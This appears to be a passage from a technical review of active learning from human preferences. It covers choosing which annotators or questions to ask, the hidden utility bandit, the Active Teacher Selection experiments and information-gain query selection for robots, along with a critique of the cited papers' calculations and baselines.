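| 4 | 2.5% | 0.06% |

The errorless teacher reduces the variance far more than the β = 1 teacher when the sign is in doubt, and still slightly more when the center of the learner's belief is two standard deviations from zero. At three standard deviations, the learner is 99.9% sure of the sign, and the β = 1 teacher reduces the variance nearly four times as much as the errorless one. As the belief narrows further around a gap Δ, the best β approaches 2.4/Δ, the value that maximizes the Fisher information.

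### Why the belief converges

Barnett and colleagues prove that, with unlimited random queries to teachers whose β is positive and finite, the belief settles on the true weights. The proof compares the true weights w* with any rival w. Each answer I multiplies the odds in favor of w* by P(I | w*) / P(I | w), so the logarithm of the odds is a running sum. The expected size of each step is

Σ P(I | w*) × ln[P(I | w*) / P(I | w)]

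where the sum is over the two possible answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and is zero only if w and w* give the answers the same probabilities. If the steps are positive on average, the sum grows without limit and the rival's probability falls to zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. If the true gap is 2 and the rival hypothesis is a gap of 6, each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the truth by about 1.3 on average when the teacher has β = 0.5, but only by 1.005 when β = 4. The learner therefore needs about 54 times as many answers from the β = 4 teacher to reach the same confidence.

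The argument fails at both extremes of β. If β = 0, all weights give each answer probability 1/2, so every step is zero. If β is infinite, every step is zero for any rival that ranks all pairs as w* does, such as double the true weights.

The queries also have to vary every feature independently. If the two restaurants in each query were always equally clean, the weight on cleanliness would cancel out and the learner could not infer it. The paper suggests giving each item its own weight when the items have no useful features, but this has the same problem. Comparisons depend only on the differences between these weights, so the theorem holds only if the learner fixes one of them in advance.

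Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a common remedy, requiring the weights to sum to zero, can also be too weak. In their example, two of the three features describe only the question, so they cancel out of every comparison, and a single constraint cannot determine their two weights.

The proof also has a gap because it treats the steps as independent, even though a greedy learner picks each teacher based on earlier answers. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for a similar greedy rule without assuming independence. They use the fact that, given everything that came before, the difference between the answer and its true probability averages zero whichever question and teacher the learner picks.

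### The experiment

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.2. The true weights lay between −10 and 10, and the learner began by treating every combination on a grid as equally likely. It then asked 100 queries about randomly generated pairs of restaurants. The researchers repeated this 100 times with new true weights, and compared five ways of choosing the teacher:

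- the lowest expected squared error
- the lowest expected log loss
- the highest β
- a random β
- always β = 1, the value that other work often assumes

All five methods used the same pairs of restaurants, so they differed only in which teacher the learner asked. Both greedy methods had lower error than the three simpler ones on both measures, and each did best on the measure it was designed to reduce. The random baseline also varied the teachers, so variety does not explain the greedy methods' advantage.

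The most informative β decreased over the 100 queries. Barnett and colleagues explain that the learner first queries highly rational teachers to find out which restaurant in a pair is better, then less rational ones to find out by how much.

### How rational were the less rational teachers?

In this experiment, weights go up to 10 and features differ by several points, so the rewards of two random restaurants typically differ by about 30 points. A teacher with β = 1 errs on about 2% of random pairs, and one with β = 4 errs on well under 1%. A learner that always asks the β = 4 teacher would therefore get fewer than one wrong answer per 100 on average, which leaves it little evidence about the scale of the weights.

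Even the β = 0.2 teacher, the least rational apart from the one who answers at random, is right about nine times in ten. For a 30-point gap, the ideal β would be 0.08, which is lower than every nonzero option the learner had. If we divided the rewards by 30 to make the typical gap 1 point, the same teachers would have β values of 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 120. The experiment shows that a learner can gain by switching from nearly perfect teachers to very good ones.

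Human annotators may be on the other side of the peak. In the language-model projects mentioned earlier, annotators disagreed on about 23% to 37% of queries, as would two people who answer independently and are each right between 87% and 76% of the time. If Boltzmann errors were the only cause of disagreement and all the gaps were equal, βΔ would be between about 1.1 and 1.9. In that range, information about the size of a gap still increases with β, so the learner should prefer the more rational annotator. However, real gaps vary, and some disagreement reflects taste.

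Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational teacher is not necessarily the most informative, but their simulations show how much this depends on the units. They drew teachers' β from 0 to 1, 0 to 2 or 0 to 3, and found that a wider range generally led to better decisions. They attribute this to the wider choice of teachers, but the wider ranges also contained more rational teachers. A typical gap Δ in their simulation is about a quarter of a point, so βΔ is usually below 1 even at β = 3.

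### What else the result depends on

The questions in the restaurant experiment were random. Liu and colleagues let the learner choose the question, the teacher or both, and measured the average error in the estimated weights after 1,000 answers. Choosing the question reduced the error more than choosing the teacher did. The error was 3.30 with random choices, 2.16 when the learner chose only the teacher, 1.48 when it chose only the question and 1.25 when it chose both.

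They also tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, after estimating a separate β for each of 14 groups of annotators on each of 22 topics. They used the learned rewards to pick the best of two to four responses, then checked the scores people had given those responses. When the learner selected 50 queries at a time, choosing only the teacher raised the average score from 68.7 to 69.3. With 100 at a time, it did slightly worse than random choice, at 69.1 against 69.3. Choosing both the question and the teacher gave the best score in both cases, about 69.7 and 69.8.

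A recommender may not need to learn the overall scale of the weights. Doubling them all leaves the ranking of restaurants unchanged, but both measures count it as an error. Bıyık and Sadigh avoid this by scoring only the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Error-free answers about enough different pairs can determine the direction. Barnett and colleagues did not test whether their method improves recommendations.

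Their learner also knows every teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues later estimated β from teachers' answers. Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test of what happens when β is wrong. They added random amounts of up to 3 to the β values that the learner used to choose questions and teachers, and performance remained stable. But the errors only made β too high, and they affected only those choices.

Finally, all 21 teachers share the same weights. Real diners disagree about spicy food, and the learner would treat someone who dislikes it as a teacher who keeps making mistakes. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work. They also attach no penalty to asking questions, so their learner never has to decide whether another question is worth asking, or plan several questions ahead.

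## The hidden utility bandit: when to ask, whom to ask and when to act

The restaurant learner only asked questions. A working recommender also has to make recommendations, and it can't make one while it is asking. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues proposed a model of this trade-off, called the hidden utility bandit, in *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Freedman and colleagues published a revised version in 2026. The agent with the apple and banana levers is a small example of a hidden utility bandit.

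Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must divide the pulls between trying machines out and playing the best one so far. The gambler sees each payout, but the learner in a hidden utility bandit sees only which item comes out.

### The parts of the problem

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. Each day, the system either recommends a conference, from which the student reads one paper, or asks a professor which of two kinds of paper is more relevant to the student's work.

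| Part | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Outcomes, each with a hidden reward | Application, benchmark and theory papers |
| Arms | Options that produce items with fixed probabilities, which the learner doesn't know | Three conferences: ICLR, ICML and AAAI |
| Teachers | People who answer queries, each with a β that the learner knows | Professors with β = 0, 0.01 and 50 |
| Costs | The fee for one answer from each teacher | Zero |
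| Query profile | The probability that each pair of items comes up when the learner asks | Random pairs |
| Discount factor, γ | The value of a point one step later, relative to a point now | 0.99 |

The learner picks the professor but not the question, which comes from the query profile. Freedman and colleagues keep the questions random to study the choice of teacher on its own. All the professors share the same hidden rewards and differ only in how reliably they report them.

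The learner tries to maximize the expected value of

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where uₜ is the reward of the paper the student reads at step t, or minus the fee if the learner asks a question instead. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 days from now counts for 0.37 of a point today. A free question still costs the learner a day's recommendation.

### Why the order of the papers is not enough

In the example, an application paper is worth 8 points, a benchmark paper 5 and a theory paper 1. Freedman and colleagues chose these values and the mix of papers at each conference arbitrarily.

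| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

A learner that knows only the order of the three kinds of paper can rule out AAAI, because ICML offers the same mix with benchmark papers in place of all the theory papers. It can't choose between ICLR and ICML. If an application paper is worth a points and the other values stay the same, ICLR is better when

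0.8a + 0.2 > 0.2a + 4

which means when a is greater than about 6.3. At a = 6, ICLR averages 5.0 and ICML 5.2, although the order of the papers is the same as before.

The learner doesn't need the number of points either. For any three values, ICLR beats ICML exactly when the gap between application and benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between benchmark and theory papers. The learner therefore needs the relative size of the two gaps, which it cannot learn from an errorless teacher's answers to these queries.

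### Turning the bandit into a planning problem

To decide when to ask, the learner has to plan under uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues convert the bandit into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard description of a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world. The conversion works as follows:

- The state consists of the hidden rewards and the conferences' mixes of papers. It never changes, whatever the learner does.
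- The actions are the three conferences and the three professors.
- The reward for recommending a conference is the expected relevance of its papers. The reward for asking a professor is minus the fee.
- The observation is a paper, if the learner recommends a conference, or a pair of paper types and the professor's preference, if it asks.

The learner starts with a belief over the possible states and updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation. Papers give evidence about the conferences' mixes, and answers give evidence about the rewards. Freedman and colleagues restrict the possible rewards and mixes to a finite grid so that the learner can calculate these updates.

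Because the state is fixed, the only difficulty is deciding what to find out. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with assistance games, in which a person and a machine work together toward a goal that only the person knows. The person may choose actions to teach the machine, so each has to plan around the other, and general methods for solving these games are too slow to be practical. In a hidden utility bandit, the teacher only answers when asked, and always by the same rule.

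### How the planner chooses an action

Even this simpler problem is usually too large to solve exactly. Active Teacher Selection, or ATS, uses an approximate planner that simulates possible futures. Before each real action, it repeats these steps many times:

1. It draws one possible state from the belief, such as "application papers are worth 6, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1", along with a mix of papers for each conference.
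2. It tries an action in that imagined world, favoring actions that did well in earlier simulations but also trying neglected ones.
3. It draws an observation with the probabilities that hold in that world, and follows the branch of a tree that matches the action and observation.
4. After a limited number of actions, it stops branching and estimates the rest of the future with a simple fixed rule, called a rollout policy.
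5. It adds up the discounted rewards and updates the average for each action along the path.

The learner then takes the first action with the highest average, observes what really happens, updates its belief and plans again. To save memory, the planner represents a belief as a weighted sample of states. It also limits how many branches it opens at each point.

Freedman and colleagues compared three rollout policies: taking any action at random, recommending conferences at random, and always recommending the conference that looks best under the current belief. The last worked best, they explain, because it most resembles what the learner would do. It also lets the planner account for the benefit of an answer, because a better belief leads to better recommendations in the rollout. With random recommendations, the rollout's average reward is the same whatever the learner has found out.

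Freedman and colleagues describe the greedy rule of Barnett and colleagues as a version of this planning with only one step of lookahead. As the number of simulations per decision grows, ATS converges on the best possible action given the learner's belief. Freedman and colleagues have no guarantee for a limited number of simulations, so they rely on experiments.

### What a question is worth

We can estimate what a good planner should do in the conference example. Suppose the learner knows the mix of papers at each of the three conferences but thinks each kind of paper is equally likely to be worth any value from 0 to 10 points. Every conference then has an expected relevance of 5.

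If the learner finds out the order, its expected values for the best, middle and worst kinds of paper become 7.5, 5 and 2.5. Averaged over the six possible orders, the best conference is then worth 6.5 points a day. An improvement of 1.5 points a day, starting tomorrow, is worth

1.5 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1.5 × 99 ≈ 149 points

A professor who never errs would reveal the full order after four or five random queries on average. The learner gives up a recommendation worth about 5 points for each query, so asking is clearly worthwhile.

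Suppose the learner finds that application papers are best and theory papers worst. It then expects 6.5 points from ICLR and 5.5 from ICML, and is 75% sure that ICLR is better. Learning the exact sizes of the gaps would let it switch to ICML in the other 25% of cases, but the average gain is only 0.125 points a day. This adds up to about 12 points, less than the learner expects from two recommendations. It should therefore stop asking about sizes almost immediately, even if it could measure them perfectly.

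In the printed example, this learner would correctly settle on ICLR. It would do so because of the order of the papers and its initial belief, without measuring the gap that determines which choice is right.

### Can the noisy professor help?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the recommender will sometimes learn more from the noisy professor (β = 0.01) than from the accurate one (β = 50), because the noisy professor's mistakes carry information about the size of a gap. The two-option calculations showed that a noisier teacher can be more informative for this reason, but these two values of β are too extreme for that to happen here.

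Suppose the learner knows that benchmark papers are worth 5 points and theory papers are worth 1, and assigns equal probability to application papers being worth 6 or 8. It asks a professor to compare an application paper with a benchmark paper, so their values differ by 1 or 3 points. The table includes a professor with β = 1, who is not in the experiment.

| Professor | Wrong answers if the gap is 1 | Wrong answers if the gap is 3 | Information per answer (bits) | Answers for a 95% reliable choice |
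|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| β = 0.01 | 49.75% | 49.25% | 0.00002 | about 108,000 |
| β = 1 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.07 | 25 |
| β = 50 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10⁶⁵ | 10⁻²² | about 10²² |

The noisy professor's answers carry more than 10¹⁷ times as much information about the size of the gap as the accurate professor's. But an episode in the experiments lasts 1,000 steps, and a learner that asked the noisy professor this question at every step would still pick the wrong value 44% of the time.

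Calculating the Fisher information leads to the same conclusion. At β = 0.01, each answer adds 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025 to the information, so the learner needs about 40,000 answers to measure a gap with a standard error of 1 point. After 1,000 answers, the standard error is still 6.3 points, nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst papers.

One answer from the noisy professor would hardly ever change the recommendation. Almost all of its value depends on the tens of thousands of answers that would have to follow, and no practical search tree is that deep. A professor with β = 1 could settle the question in 25 answers, but by the calculation above even those would be a net loss.

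### The conference experiments

Freedman and colleagues created 20 versions of the conference problem with different rewards and mixes of papers, and ran each algorithm 25 times on every version, with 1,000 steps per run. They compared ATS with two kinds of simpler method.

One baseline chose at random from all six actions, and another recommended conferences at random without asking anything. For the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, three "naive" baselines chose randomly between recommending and asking. They then estimated the rewards by inverting the choice rule, and from then on recommended the conference that looked best. Freedman and colleagues designed the naive baselines to resemble common practice in RLHF, where developers collect a fixed batch of answers before training begins.

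ATS earned the highest discounted reward and, after 1,000 steps, had the most accurate estimates of the rewards and of each conference's relevance. The naive baselines with 100 and 200 steps of exploration recommended the best conference about as often as ATS did, but earned less because they explored for longer. ATS asked fewer questions at the start and kept asking occasionally throughout.

These baselines are weak comparisons because they rely on the noisy professor's answers. With 200 steps of exploration, a naive learner asks about 100 questions, or 33 per pair of paper types. Even if the noisy professor answers all of them, the standard error of each estimated gap is about 35 points, while the true gaps are at most 7 points. The majority of 33 answers would correctly favor application papers over benchmark papers only 53% of the time.

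By that calculation, the naive learners should have chosen almost at random. Yet Freedman and colleagues report that they recommended the best conference about twice as often as a learner choosing at random. The best conference was always first on the list, so a program that picked the first option when estimates were tied or undefined could have produced this result. Freedman and colleagues do not describe how their program handled such cases.

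Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a baseline that always asks the accurate professor. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) had already used the rule of asking the most rational teacher, and on the numbers above that rule would do well here. It would need a different way of estimating rewards, because the naive formula turns a professor's perfect record into an infinite gap in estimated reward. A fair baseline for ATS would ask the accurate professor until the order was clear, then recommend the conference with the highest expected relevance. The results show that ATS beats a fixed schedule of questions to a nearly random teacher, but they don't show that it beats this simple rule.

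### Choosing the teacher or leaving it to chance

Freedman and colleagues also tested a version of ATS that decides when to ask but gets a random professor. They call this general selection, as opposed to specific selection, and consider it closer to standard RLHF, where the system doesn't choose who answers. General selection makes planning easier because the learner has one asking action instead of three. But the learner consistently earned less than with specific selection, and ended up recommending all three conferences about equally often.

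Such a complete failure is surprising, because the answers contain enough information to learn which is better, the application or the benchmark. If each professor answers a third of the questions, about 67% of the answers to that question are correct, so the majority of a few dozen answers would usually be right. If the learner also knows who gave each answer, it can ignore the other two professors and learn the order from the accurate one.

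The outcome therefore depends on which β the learner assumes when a randomly chosen professor answers, and Freedman and colleagues do not specify it. With a high β, one answer from the random professor could lead it to infer the wrong order, while with a very low β it would learn almost nothing from the accurate professor. Some of the advantage of specific selection may come from knowing who answered, which a system could record without choosing its teachers.

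### Charging for answers

In another experiment, Freedman and colleagues deducted 1 point for asking the random professor, 2 for asking the noisy one and 3 for asking the accurate one, and then multiplied all three deductions by the same factor. As the deductions grew, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, and its total reward fell slightly.

A sensible planner should respond this way, but the fees don't make it harder to choose a professor. An almost certainly correct answer for 3 points is better than a random answer for 1 point or an answer that is correct at most 52% of the time for 2 points. The choice is harder when the teacher with the lower fee is mediocre. For a gap of 1 point, a β = 1 teacher needs 11 answers to identify the better option with 95% reliability, while a β = 5 teacher needs one. If each answer also takes up a step in which the learner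 could have earned 5 points, the β = 5 teacher is the better choice unless that teacher's fee is more than 50 points higher.

### Vaccines and unreliable tests

The second application is a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are patients' symptoms. The teachers are three kinds of test that the learner uses to find out which symptoms are worse.

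| Treatment | No symptoms (8) | Cough (3) | Fever (0.5) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Vaccine B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.75 |
| No vaccine | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.0 |

Here the learner only needs to know how the symptoms rank from best to worst. Vaccine A leaves more patients without symptoms than either alternative and gives none of them a fever, so it is best however much the symptoms differ in utility. The learner therefore needs accurate tests, because it has no use for what mistakes would reveal about the size of those differences.

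Freedman and colleagues estimated the price of a symptom survey at $1.20 (ten minutes at the US federal minimum wage), an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory RT-PCR test at $62. They say they multiplied these prices by 0.05 to convert them into points, but the fees they list (0.006, 0.21 and 0.31) correspond to a factor of 0.005. When the learner asks, it also loses at least 5 points from the skipped vaccination, so even the most expensive test adds little to the total loss.

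The paper derives each test's β from published figures for its sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects. It treats sensitivity as the probability that the test "prefers" a patient without COVID-19 to one who has it, and solves the choice rule for β. The listed β values match plausible sensitivities only if the gap between these two patients is 1 point, whereas the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the experiment is 7.5 points.

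| Test | β in the experiment | Accuracy at a gap of 1 | Accuracy at a gap of 7.5 | β that keeps the original accuracy at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.36 | 59% | 94% | 0.048 |
| Antigen | 1.32 | 79% | 99.995% | 0.176 |
| RT-PCR | 2.54 | 93% | 99.9999995% | 0.339 |

This is the units problem from the first section. In the simulation, an antigen test confuses a healthy patient with a feverish one about once in 20,000 comparisons, so the trial was much easier than the published test data imply.

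Sensitivity also isn't quite the right measure, because it ignores false alarms and describes a test on one patient, while the learner compares two. Suppose a test detects 59% of infections and never gives a false alarm. A learner that compares an infected patient with a healthy one, and flips a coin when their results match, would identify the infected patient about 80% of the time.

ATS identified Vaccine A, as did the naive baselines, which ran more tests and earned less. But the baseline that gave out treatments at random without testing anyone earned slightly more than ATS during the trial. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the tests the random baseline avoided, and stress that it never learned which vaccine was best.

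The result is worse for ATS than that explanation suggests. Random treatment earns about 6.1 points per step, or 608 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. A learner could instead run ten RT-PCR tests, give treatments at random for 30 steps to learn their effects, and then give everyone Vaccine A, which would earn about 642 points. ATS earned less than this simple plan, so its planner was probably not close to the best policy. Freedman and colleagues note that this problem has five times as many possible states as the conference problem and is harder to solve.

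### Estimating β from a shared question

So far, the learner has known each teacher's β. If it doesn't, it can estimate the teachers' relative β values by asking them all the same question many times and comparing the log odds of their answers, as described in the first section. Freedman and colleagues tested this with two simulated teachers whose β values were 0.01 and 1. The learner took 1,000 random actions, estimated both values, and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, and they regard the estimates as accurate.

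The square root of 0.061 is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a teacher with β = 1 from one who is nearly random. But it is 25 times the noisy teacher's true β of 0.01, so a learner that used 0.25 to interpret that teacher's answers would shrink every gap by a factor of 25.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable. When a teacher's answers are close to random, the standard error of the log odds is about 2/√n after n answers. At a gap of 1 point, 64 answers give an error of about 0.25 in β, and measuring a β of 0.01 to within half its value would take about 160,000 answers. For the same number of answers, a wider gap reduces the error in β proportionally.

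Freedman and colleagues mention a more thorough alternative, treating each teacher's β as part of the hidden state, so that the learner updates its beliefs about both the teachers and the rewards. They did not use it because it makes the planning problem larger.

### Two bounds on the number of questions

Freedman and colleagues also give two bounds on the number of questions a learner needs to ask, but neither holds as stated. Both use p, the lowest accuracy of any teacher on any pair of items, and κ, the required confidence.

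The upper bound assumes that the learner needs r correct answers to learn the rewards, and puts the number of questions at

t ≤ r(1 − p) / (pκ)

If r is 10, p is 0.9 and κ is 0.95, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.2 questions, but ten correct answers require at least ten. The proof starts from the average number of wrong answers before the tenth correct one and leaves out the correct answers. The formula also falls as κ rises, which implies that greater confidence takes fewer questions. Correcting the argument with the same inequality gives r / (p(1 − κ)), or about 222 questions. This bound is valid but very loose, since the exact number is 13.

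The lower bound concerns a learner that asks about each pair of N items until it gets a correct answer:

t ≥ [N(N − 1)/2] × log(κ/p) / log(1 − p)

The proof takes logarithms of the inequality (1 − p)ᵗ × p ≥ κ to get t × log(1 − p) ≥ log(κ/p), then divides both sides by log(1 − p). This logarithm is negative because 1 − p is less than 1, so the division should reverse the inequality and give an upper limit on t instead of a lower one.

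The starting point is also wrong, because (1 − p)ᵗ × p is the probability of exactly t wrong answers followed by a correct one. The learner needs the probability of at least one correct answer in t attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. Setting this to at least κ gives

t ≥ log(1 − κ) / log(1 − p)

for each pair. With p = 0.9 and κ = 0.95, that means two questions per pair, where the published formula gives a negative number.

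Freedman and colleagues note that the bounds are informative only if p is above 0.5, and argue that one teacher with β above 0 is enough to ensure this. But p is the minimum over all teachers, so a single random teacher, like the one in the conference problem, brings it down to 0.5 however good the others are.

It is also a mistake to count correct answers, because a learner can't tell which answers are correct and so can't stop at the first one. Even a complete set of correct answers reveals only the order of the items.

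### Scale, expertise and fairness

ATS has worked only on very small problems, with three items and three arms. Freedman and colleagues chose tasks in which learning the rewards is harder than acting on them. When training a language model, both are hard, and the reward model is a neural network with too many possible settings to list on a grid. Freedman and colleagues suggest replacing exact updates with approximations, such as training several networks and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

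Shen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by choosing only which questions to ask. They apply the Fisher information calculation described earlier to the final layer of a neural reward model, and report that the method works well with several open language models. Their approach doesn't plan ahead or weigh one annotator's fee against another's.

Giving each teacher a single β is another simplification because, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out, people's expertise varies across the parts of a task. A professor of theory may judge theory papers well and benchmark papers badly, and a single β would make the professor look mediocre at both.

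Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may be correlated with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates are biased, the system will ask some groups less often and may miss important perspectives. Fees can have a similar effect if experts from privileged groups charge more. The researchers propose setting fairness limits on how a system distributes its questions and auditing the estimates for demographic bias.

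Such an audit would have to check more than errors, because this learner, like the restaurant learner, can mistake a difference in values for unreliability. If most professors prefer application papers and one reliably prefers theory papers, the shared-question method gives that professor a negative β, which the model doesn't allow. A system that rounded the estimate up to zero would treat that professor's consistent answers as random and stop asking for them.

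## Robots that choose their questions: uncertain to the robot, easy for the person

A robot that serves one person can't choose its teacher, but it can choose which two options to show. Sadigh and colleagues took this approach because some movements, such as an aggressive driving maneuver, are hard to demonstrate or to score with a number. Their software shows a person two short simulated drives, and the person picks the better one. To choose the drives, it searches the possible movements of the cars, rather than a list, for the pair with the highest score. In a typical question from *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), a later paper that uses a similar simulator, another car moves from the right lane into the middle one, and the person compares two ways for the robot car to respond.

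As in the restaurant experiment, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of features. Bıyık and Sadigh, who build on the same method, use four: staying in lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. They assume the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

Sadigh and colleagues found that their software learned simulated drivers' preferences faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions. But searching for each question is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured 79 seconds per driving question, and cut this to 5 to 6 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time from a pool prepared in advance. In their study with ten people, 70 answers were enough for the car to steer safely and sensibly.

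### How volume removal can favor a coin flip

Sadigh and colleagues score a question by the volume it removes, the measure that Barnett and colleagues rejected for choosing teachers. The exact form of this score is highest whenever the learner considers both answers equally likely.

Two answers may look equally likely because the learner doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. It considers every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely to be the person's favorite. To split this range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. This question gets the highest possible score even though the person can only guess at the answer.

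According to Bıyık and colleagues, the score worked in earlier experiments because the search usually failed to find the highest-scoring question, a pair of identical drives. It stopped at questions that only scored higher than similar ones, and these were often more informative.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Their remedy is to score a question by its information gain:

Information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the reward were known)

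The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward, and it comes only from the person's errors. Their difference is the same mutual information as before, calculated from the answer instead of the belief. For the fruit question in the first section, the two terms are 0.93 and 0.65 bits, so the difference is again 0.28 bits.

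To apply the score to the household robot, suppose that each meter per second away from the person's favorite speed subtracts 1 point, and that β = 1. The table compares the hard question with an easy one.

| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 2 or 8 m/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 45% | 7% |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty if the reward were known (bits) | 0.993 | 0.244 |
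| Information gain (bits) | 0.007 | 0.756 |
| Volume removed | 50% | 50% |
| Volume removed, with Bıyık and Sadigh's shortcut | 9% | 45% |

The easy question gives more than 100 times as much information, although volume removal rates the two equally. But an easy question gives little information if the robot can already predict the answer. For example, almost anyone would choose 5 meters per second over 25, and the robot knows this, so both terms are close to zero.

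The last row uses the approximation from the restaurant section, which leaves a candidate's probability unchanged if the candidate agrees with the answer. Under this approximation, a question with two identical options removes nothing, and the score favors the easy question. The flaw that Bıyık and colleagues identified therefore applies to the exact version of volume removal, but not to every version researchers have used.

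### Fewer mistakes and faster learning

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated sets of weights. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, as the learner assumed. The weights had a total length of 1 and each feature had a variance of 1, so the answers were fairly noisy. If the reward gaps were normally distributed, the simulated people would have answered about 27% of random questions wrongly.

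In some runs, people could also answer "about equal". The model for this option has a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person reliably notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

where Δ is A's reward minus B's, and P(B) is the same as P(A) with the sign of Δ reversed. With δ = 1, as in the simulations, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the gap is zero. At a gap of 3 points, they say so 10% of the time and pick the worse option 1.8% of the time, compared with 4.7% if they have to choose.

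The table gives the average number of wrong answers per simulated person.

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, "about equal" allowed | Information gain, "about equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing an object into a basket | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

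Information gain also led to faster learning on every task, with or without the extra option. When the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, learning slowed on all the tasks except the linear system, where it hardly changed.

They then tested the scores on 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people with a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, and rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart. In driving and tossing, it produced significantly more of these questions than information gain did.

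At the end, participants in the two simulations compared the behavior learned from each set of answers and preferred the behavior learned through information gain (p < 0.05). This is better evidence than the simulations, because real people may not follow the Boltzmann rule. However, the researchers first asked participants to rank the features so that their answers would be more consistent, which may have made them better teachers than usual.

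### Knowing when to stop

A robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's score, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's score exceeds its penalty. They say this rule is optimal, but they overlook in their proof that a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer.

For example, suppose a person cares only about the robot's speed (75% likely) or only about its height above the table (25%), and is equally likely to want more or less of it. One question would reveal which they care about. Another would reveal whether they want more or less speed, and a third would do the same for height, but people guess if asked about something they don't care about. The first question is worth 0.81 bits, the second 0.75 and the third 0.25. If the robot subtracts 0.85 bits for each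 question it asks, the rule makes it stop immediately. But if it asks the first question, it can then choose a follow-up worth 1 bit. The two questions together are worth 1.81 bits, which is more than the 1.70 subtracted for them.

The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the best question at each step is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best possible sequence of questions. An extended version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), withdraws this guarantee for much the same reason but keeps the stopping rule. It adds that Sadigh and colleagues' guarantee for volume removal indicates little about how well a robot learns, because that guarantee concerns only the volume removed.

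A robot that keeps asking questions for too long may also discourage the person teaching it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that information gain favors questions whose answers are uncertain, regardless of how good the options are. Even when the robot has learned a person's preferences well, it may keep showing mediocre options, so the person sees no progress.

### A separate β for each feature

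So far, β has described how reliably a person compares two options as a whole. But people may notice some features and overlook others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each question a list of β values, one per feature:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗwₗψₗ))

Here βₗ is the person's attention to feature l, wₗ is its weight, and ψₗ is the difference between the two options on that feature. If every βₗ is the same, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. If βₗ is zero, the person answers as though feature l did not exist.

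Unlike a single β, this list of β values can change which option the person is more likely to choose. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take path A or path B. Compared with B, path A gains 2 points for staying farther from the person but loses 3 for passing closer to a laptop. With β = 1 for both features, the person picks A 27% of the time. If they attend only to their own distance from the robot, they pick it 88% of the time.

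The answers depend only on the products βₗwₗ, so the robot can't tell from them whether a person ignored a feature or doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues avoid this problem by having the robot tell people what to look at. The procedure has four steps:

1. The robot learns a first estimate of the weights from the person's demonstrations.
2. It sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to find the poorly taught features, and a language model to find the irrelevant ones.
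3. It builds a new starting belief, which Merker and colleagues call an informed prior. This keeps the estimates for well-taught features, treats the weights of poorly taught features as unknown, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features toward zero.
4. It asks the question with the highest information gain. It can also name the poorly taught features and ask the person to focus on them, in which case it sets β to zero for all the others.

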